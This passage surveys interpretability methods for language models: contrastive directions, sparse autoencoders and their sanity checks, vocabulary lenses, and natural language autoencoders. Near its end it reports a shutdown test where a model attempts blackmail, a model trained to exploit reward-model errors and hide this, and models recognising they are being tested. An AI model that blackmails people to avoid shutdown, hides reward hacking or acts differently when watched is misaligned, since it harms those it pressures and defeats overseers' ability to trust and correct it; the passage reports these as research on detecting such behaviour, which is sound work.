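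The ARC direction worked on some other tasks and failed on others. These are the changes in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with picking the most probable option:

| Test | Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology questions | +20.4 | +19.7 | +5.0 |
| World history questions | +13.5 | +22.4 | +6.8 |
| TruthfulQA | +4.8 | +12.9 | +8.6 |
| TruthfulQA, using its own direction | +41.5 | +38.1 | +44.9 |
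| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible next sentence) | −11.0 | −16.7 | −26.7 |

Armstrong and colleagues attribute this to models having separate directions for different kinds of correctness. In three of the five models, the directions from ARC, biology and TruthfulQA were nearly perpendicular, with cosine similarities below 0.17 in absolute value. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the ARC and biology directions were nearly perpendicular in Qwen-2.5-1.5B too, and the ARC direction still raised its biology score by 20.4 points. The biology direction itself gave no improvement there, so it may have been a noisy estimate from too few examples.

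The tests also differ in what separates right answers from wrong ones. TruthfulQA's wrong answers are often confident misconceptions, so a direction that measures caution could score well there and be useless for science questions. HellaSwag is weak evidence either way, because even the direction derived from HellaSwag lowered accuracy on it in Gemma and Llama.

How well a direction works also depends on the answer format. On single answers, with no options to compare, Qwen-2.5-1.5B's ARC direction had an AUC of 0.693, better than the 0.578 for the model's own probabilities but far from reliable. Using an ARC direction to choose among free-form answers to trivia questions lowered accuracy by 0.7 points. Armstrong and colleagues attribute this drop to the longer, more varied wording of those answers.

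### Top-down or bottom-up?

Zou and colleagues defend the top-down approach by comparing it to psychology, which could in principle be derived from neurotransmitters but is more useful to study at its own level. They add that tracing circuits takes much manual work, and that some networks keep working after researchers remove whole layers, which is hard to explain if behaviour depends on precise chains of small parts. The argument about removing layers seems weaker, since the remaining parts may do the same job as the missing ones.

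In remarks quoted in the forum post *SAE vs. RepE*, Dan Hendrycks, one of the co-authors, later called the returns from a decade of interpretability research "roughly nonexistent" and noted that sparse autoencoders had done worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent. The post's author replied that the two approaches can coexist and pointed to Golden Gate Claude, a demonstration in which Anthropic amplified a single latent for the Golden Gate Bridge and the model kept bringing up the bridge. One commenter listed several known faults of sparse autoencoders, such as finding different features in each training run, but still wanted an unsupervised method that would find all of a model's features.

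The best reason to want a finer decomposition is that it might reveal a harmful habit nobody suspects, which contrasting prompts and a probe's labels can't do. Its dictionary would need an entry for the habit, and someone would have to recognise it. A finer decomposition could also show what a mixed direction contains, as Tiwari and colleagues' decomposition did for a truth probe.

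## How does a sparse autoencoder find directions without labels?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that turns an activation into a short list of active dictionary entries and rebuilds the activation from that list. It learns the dictionary from unlabelled activations. Training an SAE is the first of three steps that Sharkey and colleagues describe for reverse engineering a network: taking it apart, describing the parts, and testing the descriptions.

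### Encoder, sparsity rule and decoder

The encoder turns an activation h into a code z, which has one number for each latent. The decoder turns the code back into an approximate activation ĥ:

z = σ(E h + a)

ĥ = D z + b

Here E and D are matrices, a and b are lists of constants, and σ is a rule that sets most of the code to zero. Written out, the second line is

ĥ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

where each d is a column of D. This is the same sum as in the linear representation hypothesis, with the columns as estimates of the model's own directions. Each latent also has a row of E, which reads its strength from the activation. The row and the column can differ, just as the best vector for reading "cat" can differ from the one the model writes.

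Training adjusts both matrices to lower a loss, averaged over millions or billions of activations:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ · S(z)

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second penalises codes with many active entries, and λ sets the strength of that penalty. Neither term refers to meaning, but if the model builds each activation from a few features, those features should make an efficient dictionary, so researchers hope that training will find them.

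The earliest SAEs for language models used an L1 penalty, where S(z) is the sum of all the strengths in the code. In these SAEs, σ is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The penalty removes weak entries but also makes strong ones too small, because every unit of strength adds to the loss.

TopK keeps the k largest entries, sets the rest to zero, and needs no penalty. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI adopted it in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) because it avoids the shrinkage and lets researchers choose the number of active latents directly. Its drawback is that it gives simple and complicated activations the same number of latents.

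JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold and sets activations below it to zero, leaving those above it unchanged. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) combined it with an L0 penalty, which depends on how many latents are active but not on how strongly. This lets the number of active latents vary from token to token. Training is harder because a small change in a threshold usually leaves that number the same, so they had to approximate the gradient used in training.

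### A dictionary with three latents

Suppose activations have two coordinates and the dictionary has three directions: d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8). The encoder computes the dot product of the activation with each direction, and all bias terms are zero. For the activation (3, 4), the dot products are 3, 4 and 5. TopK with k = 1 keeps only the largest, which gives the code (0, 0, 5). The reconstruction is 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), so a single latent exactly reproduces an activation with two non-zero coordinates.

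We can also compare possible codes under an L1 penalty with λ = 1:

| Code | Reconstruction | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4, 0) | (3, 4) | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| (0, 0, 5) | (3, 4) | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| (0, 0, 4.5) | (2.7, 3.6) | 0.25 | 4.5 | 4.75 |

The penalty favours the single latent, but the loss is lowest when its strength is 4.5 instead of the correct 5. TopK and JumpReLU avoid this shrinkage.

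The activation (3, 5) has readings of 3, 5 and 5.8, so TopK rebuilds it as 5.8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.48, 4.64), leaving an error of (−0.48, 0.36). If many activations pointed this way, training would turn d₃ towards them to reduce the error. The data and the loss therefore determine the direction before anyone knows what it represents.

### From a direction to a name

A newly trained latent is identified only by a number. To name it, researchers run a large body of text through the model and the SAE, collect the passages where the latent is most active, and ask a language model what those passages have in common.

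*Qwen-Scope* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a Qwen3 model that answered an English prompt partly in Chinese. The team ranked the latents by how strongly they activated on the faulty answer and found that latent 6159, which is associated with Chinese text, was highly active. Suppressing it removed the Chinese from the answer.

The label then needs testing on new text. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, gave GPT-4o-mini up to 15 passages per latent and asked for a short description. A separate copy of the model received the description and 100 test passages, half of which activated the latent, and predicted which ones did. The score is its accuracy, so guessing gives 0.5. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, adapted a stricter version to images. Their language model predicts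 how active the latent is on each patch of an image, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and true values.

A label can pass such a test and still be too broad. Gao and colleagues mention a latent that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "the word stop" covers all of these cases and scores well, although it is wrong for most other uses of the word. Random passages seldom expose the mistake because few of them contain "stop". Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) survey 138 studies in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* and count a label as well supported only if it also holds up on hard negatives, which are passages that resemble the real cases but should leave the latent inactive.

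### From small models to open suites

Two groups applied SAEs to language models in 2023. Cunningham and colleagues trained them on Pythia-70M, a model with 70 million weights. According to Chiaburu and colleagues, the resulting latents mixed fewer unrelated meanings than directions from PCA did. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic used a single-layer transformer. The latents found in this early work included some for DNA sequences and legal terminology.

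In 2024 the dictionaries became much larger. Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained one with 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, but only 12 million were alive, and the rest were dead, meaning they had stopped activating. Gao and colleagues trained one with 16 million latents on GPT-4, and only 7% were dead. To reduce the number of dead latents, they started each latent with identical reading and writing vectors and added a second loss that trained dead latents to reconstruct what the live ones had missed.

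Few outsiders can study GPT-4 or Claude from the inside, so the open suites matter more for most research. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares five of them, including its own for the instruction-tuned Qwen3 models:

| Suite | Models | Activations covered | Sparsity rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Scope | Llama-3.1-8B | Residual stream, attention, MLP | TopK |
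| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 | Residual stream, attention, MLP | JumpReLU |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 | Residual stream, attention, MLP | JumpReLU |
| Qwen-Scope | Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 | Residual stream | TopK |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAE | Qwen3, instruction-tuned | Residual stream, attention, MLP | JumpReLU |

Attention and MLP are the two parts of a transformer layer. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP processes each position separately.

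Training one SAE takes relatively little computation. Korznikov and colleagues trained one with 73,728 latents on one layer of Gemma-2-2B in about 12 hours on a single A100 graphics card. But an SAE of this size has about 340 million weights, so one for each of the model's 26 layers would bring the total to about 8.8 billion, more than three times as many as the model has. For the first Gemma Scope suite, Lieberum and colleagues used over 20% as much computation as training GPT-3 took, and stored about 20 pebibytes of activations. The second suite covers Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion weights (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, *Gemma Scope 2*, 2025). It required about 110 petabytes of storage and training over a trillion weights, according to Google DeepMind's announcement, also titled *Gemma Scope 2* (2025).

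Covering a whole model requires training many SAEs, because each ordinary SAE fits one layer of one model at one sparsity setting. *Qwen-Scope* covers every layer of seven models at two sparsity settings, for a total of 544 separate SAEs. The same latent number, such as 6159, refers to unrelated latents in different SAEs.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

An SAE never rebuilds activations perfectly. The usual measure of this error is the fraction of variance unexplained, which is the SAE's average squared error divided by the average squared error from always guessing the mean activation. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports this fraction for many open SAEs. On layer 6 of Gemma-2-2B, a Gemma Scope dictionary with about 16,000 latents left 23% of the variance unexplained when about 38 latents were active at a time, and 19% when about 76 were.

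These percentages are hard to compare between suites because a few activations, often those at the first token, are much larger than the rest. An activation 100 times as long as the others can count 10,000 times as much in a squared error, so an SAE may score well mainly by reconstructing these few. The Qwen team filtered them out during training but did not specify the exact threshold.

A second measure is how much worse the model predicts the next token when researchers replace the activation with its reconstruction. When Gao and colleagues did this to GPT-4 with their largest SAE, GPT-4 predicted only as well as a model trained with 10% of its computation. By an older measure, the same SAE preserved 98.2% of performance. The 10% figure is more informative, because the older measure compares the damage with that from setting the whole activation to zero, which is so destructive that almost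 any reconstruction looks good beside it.

Lieberum and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders left about the same share of variance unexplained in attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream, but that errors in the residual stream harmed the model's predictions most. They attribute this to the residual stream carrying everything that later layers receive, while one layer's attention or MLP output is only a small addition to it.

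Larger dictionaries reduce the error, but perhaps not to zero. Gao and colleagues fit the trend much better when they assumed that some error remains however many latents they add. They suggest that activations may contain unstructured noise, or structure that a sparse sum can't capture.

The missing part also complicates experiments. If we change a latent and then replace the activation with the new reconstruction, the output changes partly because of our edit and partly because of the reconstruction error. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a simple correction, which is to add the error back:

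h′ = h + D(z′ − z)

Here z′ is the edited code. In the earlier example, h = (3, 5) has the code (0, 0, 5.8). To raise the third latent to 7.8, we add 2 × (0.6, 0.8) to h and get (4.2, 6.6), which is ordinary steering with that latent's direction.

### Do the standard tests show that an SAE has learned anything?

Good reconstruction doesn't prove that an SAE has found the model's own features. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary could have a separate latent for every activation. Such a dictionary would be perfectly accurate and sparse without explaining anything.

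Korznikov and colleagues tested whether SAEs find the true directions by using artificial activations, for which those directions are known. They made 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and built each activation by adding up about 20 of them. They then trained four kinds of SAE, each with the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the true directions, and the other three recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them common ones. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% and the others recovered almost none.

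This test is probably harder than the real task in one respect, because its active features interfere with each other more. Random directions in 100 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.1, so 20 active features disturb the reading of any one by roughly 45% of its strength. With 50 active features in 2,048 dimensions, one of Qwen-Scope's settings, the disturbance is about 16%. But real features are also correlated, which Korznikov and colleagues expect to make recovery harder. The test does show that a dictionary can explain a respectable share of the variance even when it is mostly wrong.

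For real activations, they trained SAEs in which one part stayed random. One version fixed the decoder's directions at their random starting values, and another fixed the encoder. A third, the "soft-frozen" decoder, let each direction move as long as its cosine similarity with its starting value stayed at 0.8 or above. These are the results on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B for ordinary SAEs and the baselines that came close to them:

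| Test | Ordinary SAE | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of labels on new text | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Predicting a concept from a single latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

In the last test, a successful edit makes the model place Paris in Japan while it still says that Parisians speak French.

A "soft-frozen" decoder can still learn a lot. A direction can have a similarity of 0.8 with its random start and 0.6 with some useful direction perpendicular to that start, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. The fully frozen decoder is a better test of whether learned directions matter. It did clearly worse than the ordinary SAE on two measures, explaining 0.58 of the variance and scoring 0.57 to 0.62 on editing facts. But it matched the ordinary SAE at predicting concepts from one latent (both scored 0.70 at a slightly different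 sparsity setting). With 73,728 random latents to choose from, one will often match a concept by chance.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the language model instead of the SAE. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies of those models with random weights. Labels for the random copies scored about as well as labels for the trained models, especially in the larger models. Scores fell to near chance only in a control where every occurrence of a token got a new random vector.

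A possible explanation, suggested by the control, is that a random network still gives each token a consistent vector, so an SAE can find latents that respond to a single word, and labels for such latents are easy to test. One latent from a randomised Pythia-6.9B was active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving" and "Tony Stark". Its automatic label described nouns for people or bodies with authority, so a label can sound abstract even when the pattern is trivial.

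Heap and colleagues therefore also measured how widely each latent's activity spread across different tokens. In trained models, the spread increased in later layers, and some latents responded to many different words and still had accurate labels. In random models, the spread stayed low, and latents with a wider spread tended to have worse labels. This agrees with earlier work by Bricken and colleagues, whose labelling scores did separate a trained one-layer model from a random one. Together, the two results are good evidence that SAEs pick up something the model has learned, and that an average labelling score can hide it.

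Both groups of critics accept this reading. Korznikov and colleagues call their results a criticism of evaluation methods, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm", and Heap and colleagues say that SAEs may well capture more from trained models than from random ones. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) independently supports blaming the tests. Two of the six tests in SAEBench, a standard collection, could give lower scores the longer an SAE trained. On the test of predicting a concept from one latent, Chanin found that the scores of two single runs must differ by about 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. The gap between ordinary and randomised SAEs on that test is 0.03, which is below that threshold.

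However, faulty tests don't show that SAEs work. Plain squared error separated different SAEs more clearly than any SAEBench score did, but in the artificial test squared error looked acceptable even when most of the directions were wrong.

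## What do methods that answer in words reveal?

Someone has to work out a name for each latent in a sparse autoencoder, and the name may be wrong. Two other families of methods skip this step because their output is already in words. Lenses use one direction for each token in the model's vocabulary. Natural language autoencoders describe a whole activation in a few short paragraphs, without using a dictionary of directions.

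### Reading an activation through the vocabulary

The logit lens applies the model's output matrix, which normally comes after the last layer, to a vector from an intermediate layer and lists the tokens with the highest scores. This takes almost no compute and works fairly well in late layers, where the vector is close to its final form. In earlier layers the list is often meaningless, though the vector may hold the same information in different coordinates.

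The tuned lens adds a correction at each layer (a linear map plus a constant), trained to match the model's final prediction. As a result, it predicts the answer well but shows the steps before it poorly. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) compares the tuned lens with the logit lens on a question whose answer is "red" and whose unstated intermediate step is "Mars". The tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the way through the network onwards. The logit lens did find "Mars", but before 58% it produced fragments such as "vah" and "valea".

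### How the Jacobian lens works

Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic built a lens by measuring which words a model becomes more likely to produce, now or later in the text, when its activation changes slightly.

The tool for this is the Jacobian, a table of how strongly each output of a function responds to each input. If raising coordinate 3 of an activation by 0.01 raises coordinate 7 of the final vector by 0.02, the entry for that pair is 2. For each layer ℓ, the researchers computed

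Jℓ = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

Here h(ℓ, t) is the activation at layer ℓ and position t, and h(final, t′) is the final vector at the same position or a later one. The average is over positions and 1,000 passages of ordinary text, although 10 passages were enough to beat the other two lenses.

The averaging matters because a Jacobian from one prompt also reflects how the model uses a concept in that prompt. If a prompt asks for the opposite of "small", strengthening the concept "small" might make the model more likely to write "big". Averaging over many unrelated passages should mostly cancel such effects and leave the general tendency to write "small".

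To read an activation, we multiply it by this matrix and then apply the model's usual last steps:

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(Jℓ h))

W is the output matrix, norm is the model's final normalisation, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Each row of the product W Jℓ is one token's lens vector at layer ℓ. Setting Jℓ to the identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged, gives the logit lens.

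Suppose the output matrix scores "spider" with (1, 0) and "ant" with (0, 1), and the later layers swap the two coordinates. For the activation (1, 4), the logit lens gives "spider" 1 and "ant" 4. The Jacobian lens first turns the activation into (4, 1), so it correctly gives "spider" the higher score, 4 to 1. At this layer, the Jacobian lens vector for "spider" is (0, 1).

### Swapping one word for another

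A readout could list a word that plays no part in the model's computation, so Gurnee and colleagues also changed activations along the lens vectors. They gave Claude models the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". "Spider" appeared in the lens at intermediate layers, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. They then swapped the strengths of the "spider" and "ant" vectors and left the rest of the activation unchanged. For example, if "spider" had strength 4 and "ant" had strength 1, the swap would set "spider" to 1 and "ant" to 4. This changed the model's answer from 8 to 6.

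On 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the matching new answer in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concepts took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answers did. This suggests that the model computes the concept first and then uses it, rather than that the vector for "spider" already contains some "8" and the swap changes the answer directly.

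Another experiment tested whether one vector works for many purposes. After "France" is replaced with "China", the model should give China's capital, language or continent, depending on the question. The researchers tried 12 swaps on each of 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and number words. The correct new answer ranked first in 76 of the 192 trials, and in 101 when the swap was applied at double strength. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words, and they failed more often where the original concept was only weakly present in the lens.

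### A small share of the activation

To estimate how many lens vectors are active at once, Gurnee and colleagues rebuilt activations from them, adding vectors until the next one helped no more than a random direction would. This typically took about 25 vectors, which together explained at most 10% of the variance beyond what the same number of random directions explained.

Twenty-five active vectors may represent fewer than 25 separate ideas. For example, after the model had read just "shark", the lens also listed "whale", "fish" and "ocean". In lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words the model had read so far were present at any comma.

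The lens vectors have a large effect on the model's answers despite their small share of variance. For each intermediate concept in the 50 questions, and for others like them, the researchers built a contrastive direction without using the lens, then split it into a part made of lens vectors and a remainder. The lens part held 10–15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the remainder. When the researchers also stopped the remainder from changing the lens vectors' strengths in later layers, swapping it succeeded in 6% of trials.

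### What the lens misses

Some information affects the model's output without passing through the lens vectors. In one test, Claude read a Spanish passage, and the researchers swapped the lens vector for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, Claude now named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The word "Spanish" appeared in the lens during both tasks, so its presence alone did not show that the model was using it for the task.

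The lens can also miss information that the model uses. Claude could continue a text with lines of a fixed width and break them in about the right place, even though no numbers appeared in the lens. Numbers appeared only when a question required Claude to state the width or reason about it. An empty readout is therefore weak evidence that information is absent. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a harmful habit could likewise become so automatic that it no longer appears in the lens.

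In roughly the first third of the network, the lens's readouts are mostly noise. Those layers may hold nothing the model could put into words, or the lens may fail to read what they hold. In the last few layers, the lens mainly shows the next token. Some readouts from the layers in between also make no sense.

### Concepts longer than one token

Each lens vector corresponds to one token, but many names consist of several. For a question that depended on photosynthesis, the Jacobian lens's closest output was "phot". Adding up the vectors of a name's tokens doesn't solve this, because "black hole" and "hole black" would have the same sum.

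Gurnee and colleagues tried two extensions. Their template lens starts from a list of about 12,700 common words. For each word, Claude writes passages that stop just before the word would appear. The researchers average the model's activations at the end of these passages, subtract the average for other words, and correct for directions in which activations generally vary a lot. The template lens worked about equally well for words of one to four tokens, but sometimes skipped to the answer, as the tuned lens does. For their oracle lens, the researchers train additional models to propose phrases and turn them into vectors. This removes the need for a fixed list but takes much more computation.

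Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, offer a cheaper method called Concept Lens. One of their prompts asks Llama-3.1-8B to name the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. The answer is "event horizon", and the model should first work out that the object is a black hole. The Jacobian lens ranks "black" eighth. Concept Lens then works in two steps:

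- **Propose:** The model sees the original prompt and a first token from the lens, such as "black", and completes it into possible concepts.
- **Score:** The model reads each candidate in a fixed text that tells it to remember the concept, followed by a sentence about Paris. The activations during that sentence, minus their usual values, give the candidate's direction. The method ranks candidates by how well their directions match the original activation, after converting both to the lens's coordinates.

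The researchers tested this on 2,400 prompts in each of five models with 8 to 70 billion weights. They also tried R-lens, a variant of the Jacobian lens designed to work better in early layers. These are the averages over the five models:

| Method | Target among the candidates (%) | Target in the top ten (%) | Top ten when researchers added the target (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Lens with Jacobian lens | 43.5 | 36.6 | 89.0 |
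| Concept Lens with R-lens | 61.7 | 54.5 | 89.9 |
| Template lens | 25.7 | 21.7 | 74.0 |

The last column shows that finding candidates is harder than ranking them. Much of the template lens's disadvantage comes from its candidate list, which contained only about a quarter of the targets even after Gong and colleagues tripled the list's size.

The proposing step uses the prompt, so the model might guess "black hole" from the wording alone. But the ranking does depend on the activation. When the candidates were held fixed, replacing the activation with one from a prompt about another concept moved that concept up the ranking. Swapping concept directions also put the new answer in the model's top ten and pushed the old one out in 16–59% of trials, depending on the model and lens. Random directions did so in about 1%. Nobody can check whether the model formed the expected concept on every prompt,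 so some of the misses may not be errors by the method.

Preparation is quick once a lens exists. For the 27-billion-weight Qwen3.6 model, preparing 52 layers took 0.1 hours on an A100 graphics card. The template lens needed 20–30 hours and $1,500–2,000 for writing the passages.

### From a dictionary to a description

A natural language autoencoder works like a sparse autoencoder but represents an activation as English text instead of a list of active latents. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) builds one from two copies of the model under study. The first copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation in place of one word of its prompt and writes a description. The second, the reconstructor, estimates the original activation from the description alone.

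Untrained copies write nonsense about activations, so the researchers start with ordinary supervised training. They cut passages off at random points, save the activation at the last token, and have Claude summarise the shortened text. The verbaliser learns to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. At this stage, the reconstructions explain about 30–40% of the variance in the activations.

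Reinforcement learning then improves both copies. The verbaliser writes several descriptions of one activation, and the reward for each is minus the squared reconstruction error. If the activation is (0.6, 0.8), a description that leads to the estimate (0.8, 0.6) has an error of 0.08, while one that leads to (1, 0) has an error of 0.80. Training makes descriptions like the first more likely and, at the same time, makes the reconstructor's estimates more accurate. A penalty keeps the verbaliser's writing close to its starting style.

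The finished autoencoders for three Claude models explained 60–80% of the variance. That range isn't directly comparable with the lens's 10%, which measures only what lens vectors add beyond random directions. Training also made the descriptions more informative about facts the researchers could check, though some gains were small. On one classification test, accuracy for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%.

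Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered the high reconstruction scores only slightly, so most of the useful information seems to be in the descriptions' ordinary meaning rather than in a private code between the two copies.

### Can the descriptions be trusted?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested one description by editing it. Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the description at the end of that line mentioned a planned rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and used the difference between the two estimates as a steering vector. Adding it at that one position changed the rhyme about half the time, though some of the new endings were odd.

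The descriptions also contain many invented details. For a text about Korean historical records, the description named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Such false claims remained about as common throughout training. Broad themes were more reliable than names and quotations, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true.

Deleting true claims from a description damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to identify individual errors. These checks all test claims about the input text. They don't measure how often the verbaliser is wrong about what the model is planning or believes, which is much harder to check.

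An activation oracle is a related tool that answers questions about an activation, such as which language a text is in. Researchers train it on questions whose answers they already know. We can ask it exactly what we want to know, but the question may also suggest an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained some oracles and found that rewording a question could change the scores by 10%. One oracle produced a made-up story about memorable brand names when asked about an answer on bypassing electronic locks.

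### Does a good reconstruction explain anything?

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object to treating reconstruction as a test of whether a description is true. Their example is a description that says the activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right activation. If so, the second could be missing or false without affecting the score.

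We can test this objection with an activation of two numbers, where the first records apologetic words and the second records a plan to soften the news. If the two always occur together, the activation is (1, 1) whenever there are apologetic words, so mentioning the plan does not improve the reconstruction and the objection holds completely. Suppose instead that half of the apologetic texts give (1, 1) and half give (1, 0). If a description mentions only the words, the reconstructor's best guess is (1, 0.5), with a squared error of 0.25. Stating correctly whether there is a plan reduces the error to 0, and stating it incorrectly raises the error to 1, so in this case training rewards the true statement.

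However, reconstruction rewards the statement only for giving the right value of the second number. If that number actually indicates that the text is polite, the phrase "deciding to soften bad news" will score equally well, as long as the verbaliser and reconstructor use it consistently. So reconstruction can make a description include real differences between activations, but it can't establish what those differences do in the model. Labels for sparse autoencoder latents and accurate probes have the same weakness. It is easier to overlook in a fluent paragraph, which already reads like an explanation.

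The couplet experiment partly answers the objection, since behaviour often changed as the edited description predicted. Šekrst and Geld accept this evidence but point out that it comes from steering, not from the reconstruction score. As a routine check, they recommend the same procedure of editing the claim about the model's purpose, seeing whether the reconstruction changes, and steering with the difference. This seems right, and it makes their criticism an argument for testing the method further rather than abandoning it.

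The check is less decisive for claims about beliefs. Descriptions of Opus 4.6's activations often mentioned that it was being tested, even when the model never wrote this. Such mentions became rarer when researchers made the test prompts more realistic, and steering the model towards or away from awareness of testing changed them as expected. But the results would be the same if the activations represented only that the prompt looked artificial, and not a belief about being tested.

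### One token or a whole sentence

Researchers have used all these methods on a test in which an AI system reads emails about its planned shutdown and discovers material it could use for blackmail. The models and positions differ, but the readouts give a sense of the level of detail:

| Method | Example of a readout |
|---|---|
| Jacobian lens | "black" |
| Template lens | "blackmail" |
| Oracle lens | "blackmail him by revealing" |
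| Natural language autoencoder | "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me" |

A list of tokens shows which concepts are present but not how they are related. The tokens "reward" and "even" could mean that even numbers earn a reward or that they lose one, while a sentence can specify which. The extra detail also gives the verbaliser more chances to be wrong.

The Jacobian lens also listed "fake" and "fictional" in this test. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the vectors for these and similar words from Sonnet 4.5, attempted blackmail rose from 0 to 13 of 180 runs. Explicit statements that the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%. Since the model's written reasoning changed too, the experiment can't separate the effect of suppressing silent recognition from the effect of the model no longer writing that the scenario was a test.

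A model with a planted secret allows a fairer comparison, because the right answer is known. Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in reward models, the programs that score answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. On ordinary questions such as "What is 17 times 23?", the Jacobian lens listed "reward" and "bias" among this model's top 25 tokens. It listed neither word for a model without the secret. The logit lens didn't list either word, even for the model with the secret.

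Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that natural language autoencoder descriptions of such a model sometimes named the invented Oxford study from which it had learned about the errors. An AI investigator with these descriptions could identify the cause of the behaviour without seeing the model's training data, but sparse autoencoders did not reliably help it do so. This is good evidence that the descriptions can reveal more than the visible text, though it comes from one artificial case. The result also depended on the layer, since descriptions from later layers did not mention reward models. The researchers started the autoencoder from the audited model's own weights, so the experiment doesn't show whether one built for another version or a smaller model would have worked.

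The Jacobian lens gives each token a fixed vector at each layer, which we can use for reading or steering. Natural language autoencoders don't give each sentence a fixed vector, so to get a direction for one claim, we have to edit the description and subtract the reconstructions from the original and edited text. The result depends on the rest of the description.

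## How fine is the detail, and is there a right level of it?

To describe how a model handles French, we might study a whole layer, a single direction for French, or dozens of latents for verb endings and function words. Descriptions at all of these levels of detail can be accurate, but they leave out different things. The size of an SAE's dictionary also affects which latents it contains, so it isn't obvious that any one level belongs to the model itself.

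### From a whole layer to a single link

The coarsest unit is a whole layer. Researchers can copy all of a layer's activations from one run into another and see how the output changes. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) uses this method to study how models generate text in several languages. Copied activations began to affect the output at layers 15 and 16, whether or not the two runs had matching content. Matching content made a difference only from layer 17. Information about the language seems to take effect slightly earlier than information about the content. Because the method copies the whole layer at once, it can't show which part of the activation holds the information about the language.

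A contrastive direction, such as a model's average activation on French text minus its average on English text, is finer. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a benchmark that uses such directions to control which language Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answers in. The direction treats French as a single property. A probe can draw narrower distinctions, such as French from Spanish or past tense from present, if someone has labelled examples of each.

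Neurons are hard to place in this order. A neuron is a tiny part of the network, but it often responds to several unrelated things, so its meaning can be broader than a probe's.

SAE latents can divide French into parts that people haven't labelled. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025), the automatic labels for French latents in layers 5, 8 and 9 mostly described verb endings, other word parts and basic function words. In layers 11 to 14, the labels described phrase boundaries, sentence structure and the flow of conversation.

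A latent that looks specific to French may be shared with other languages. In *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), researchers removed the directions of the top two French latents at each layer. This made the model worse at predicting French text and, in some layers, Spanish text, but hardly changed its predictions of Japanese text. In six layers, one of the two French latents was also among the top two for Spanish. In some layers, removing both latents together harmed French predictions much more than the sum of the effects of removing each alone, so testing one latent at a time can understate a group's effect.

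The finest unit is a link between two latents, such as the amount by which a latent for French text strengthens a latent for producing the word "grand". These are the distinctions that each unit allows:

| Unit | What it can distinguish | What it can't distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| Whole layer | The depth at which language starts to affect the output | Language from everything else in the layer |
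| Contrastive direction | French answers from English ones | French from anything else that differs between the two sets |
| Probe | Any properties with labelled examples | Anything without labels |
| Neuron | When one component of the network is active | French from unrelated things that activate the same neuron |
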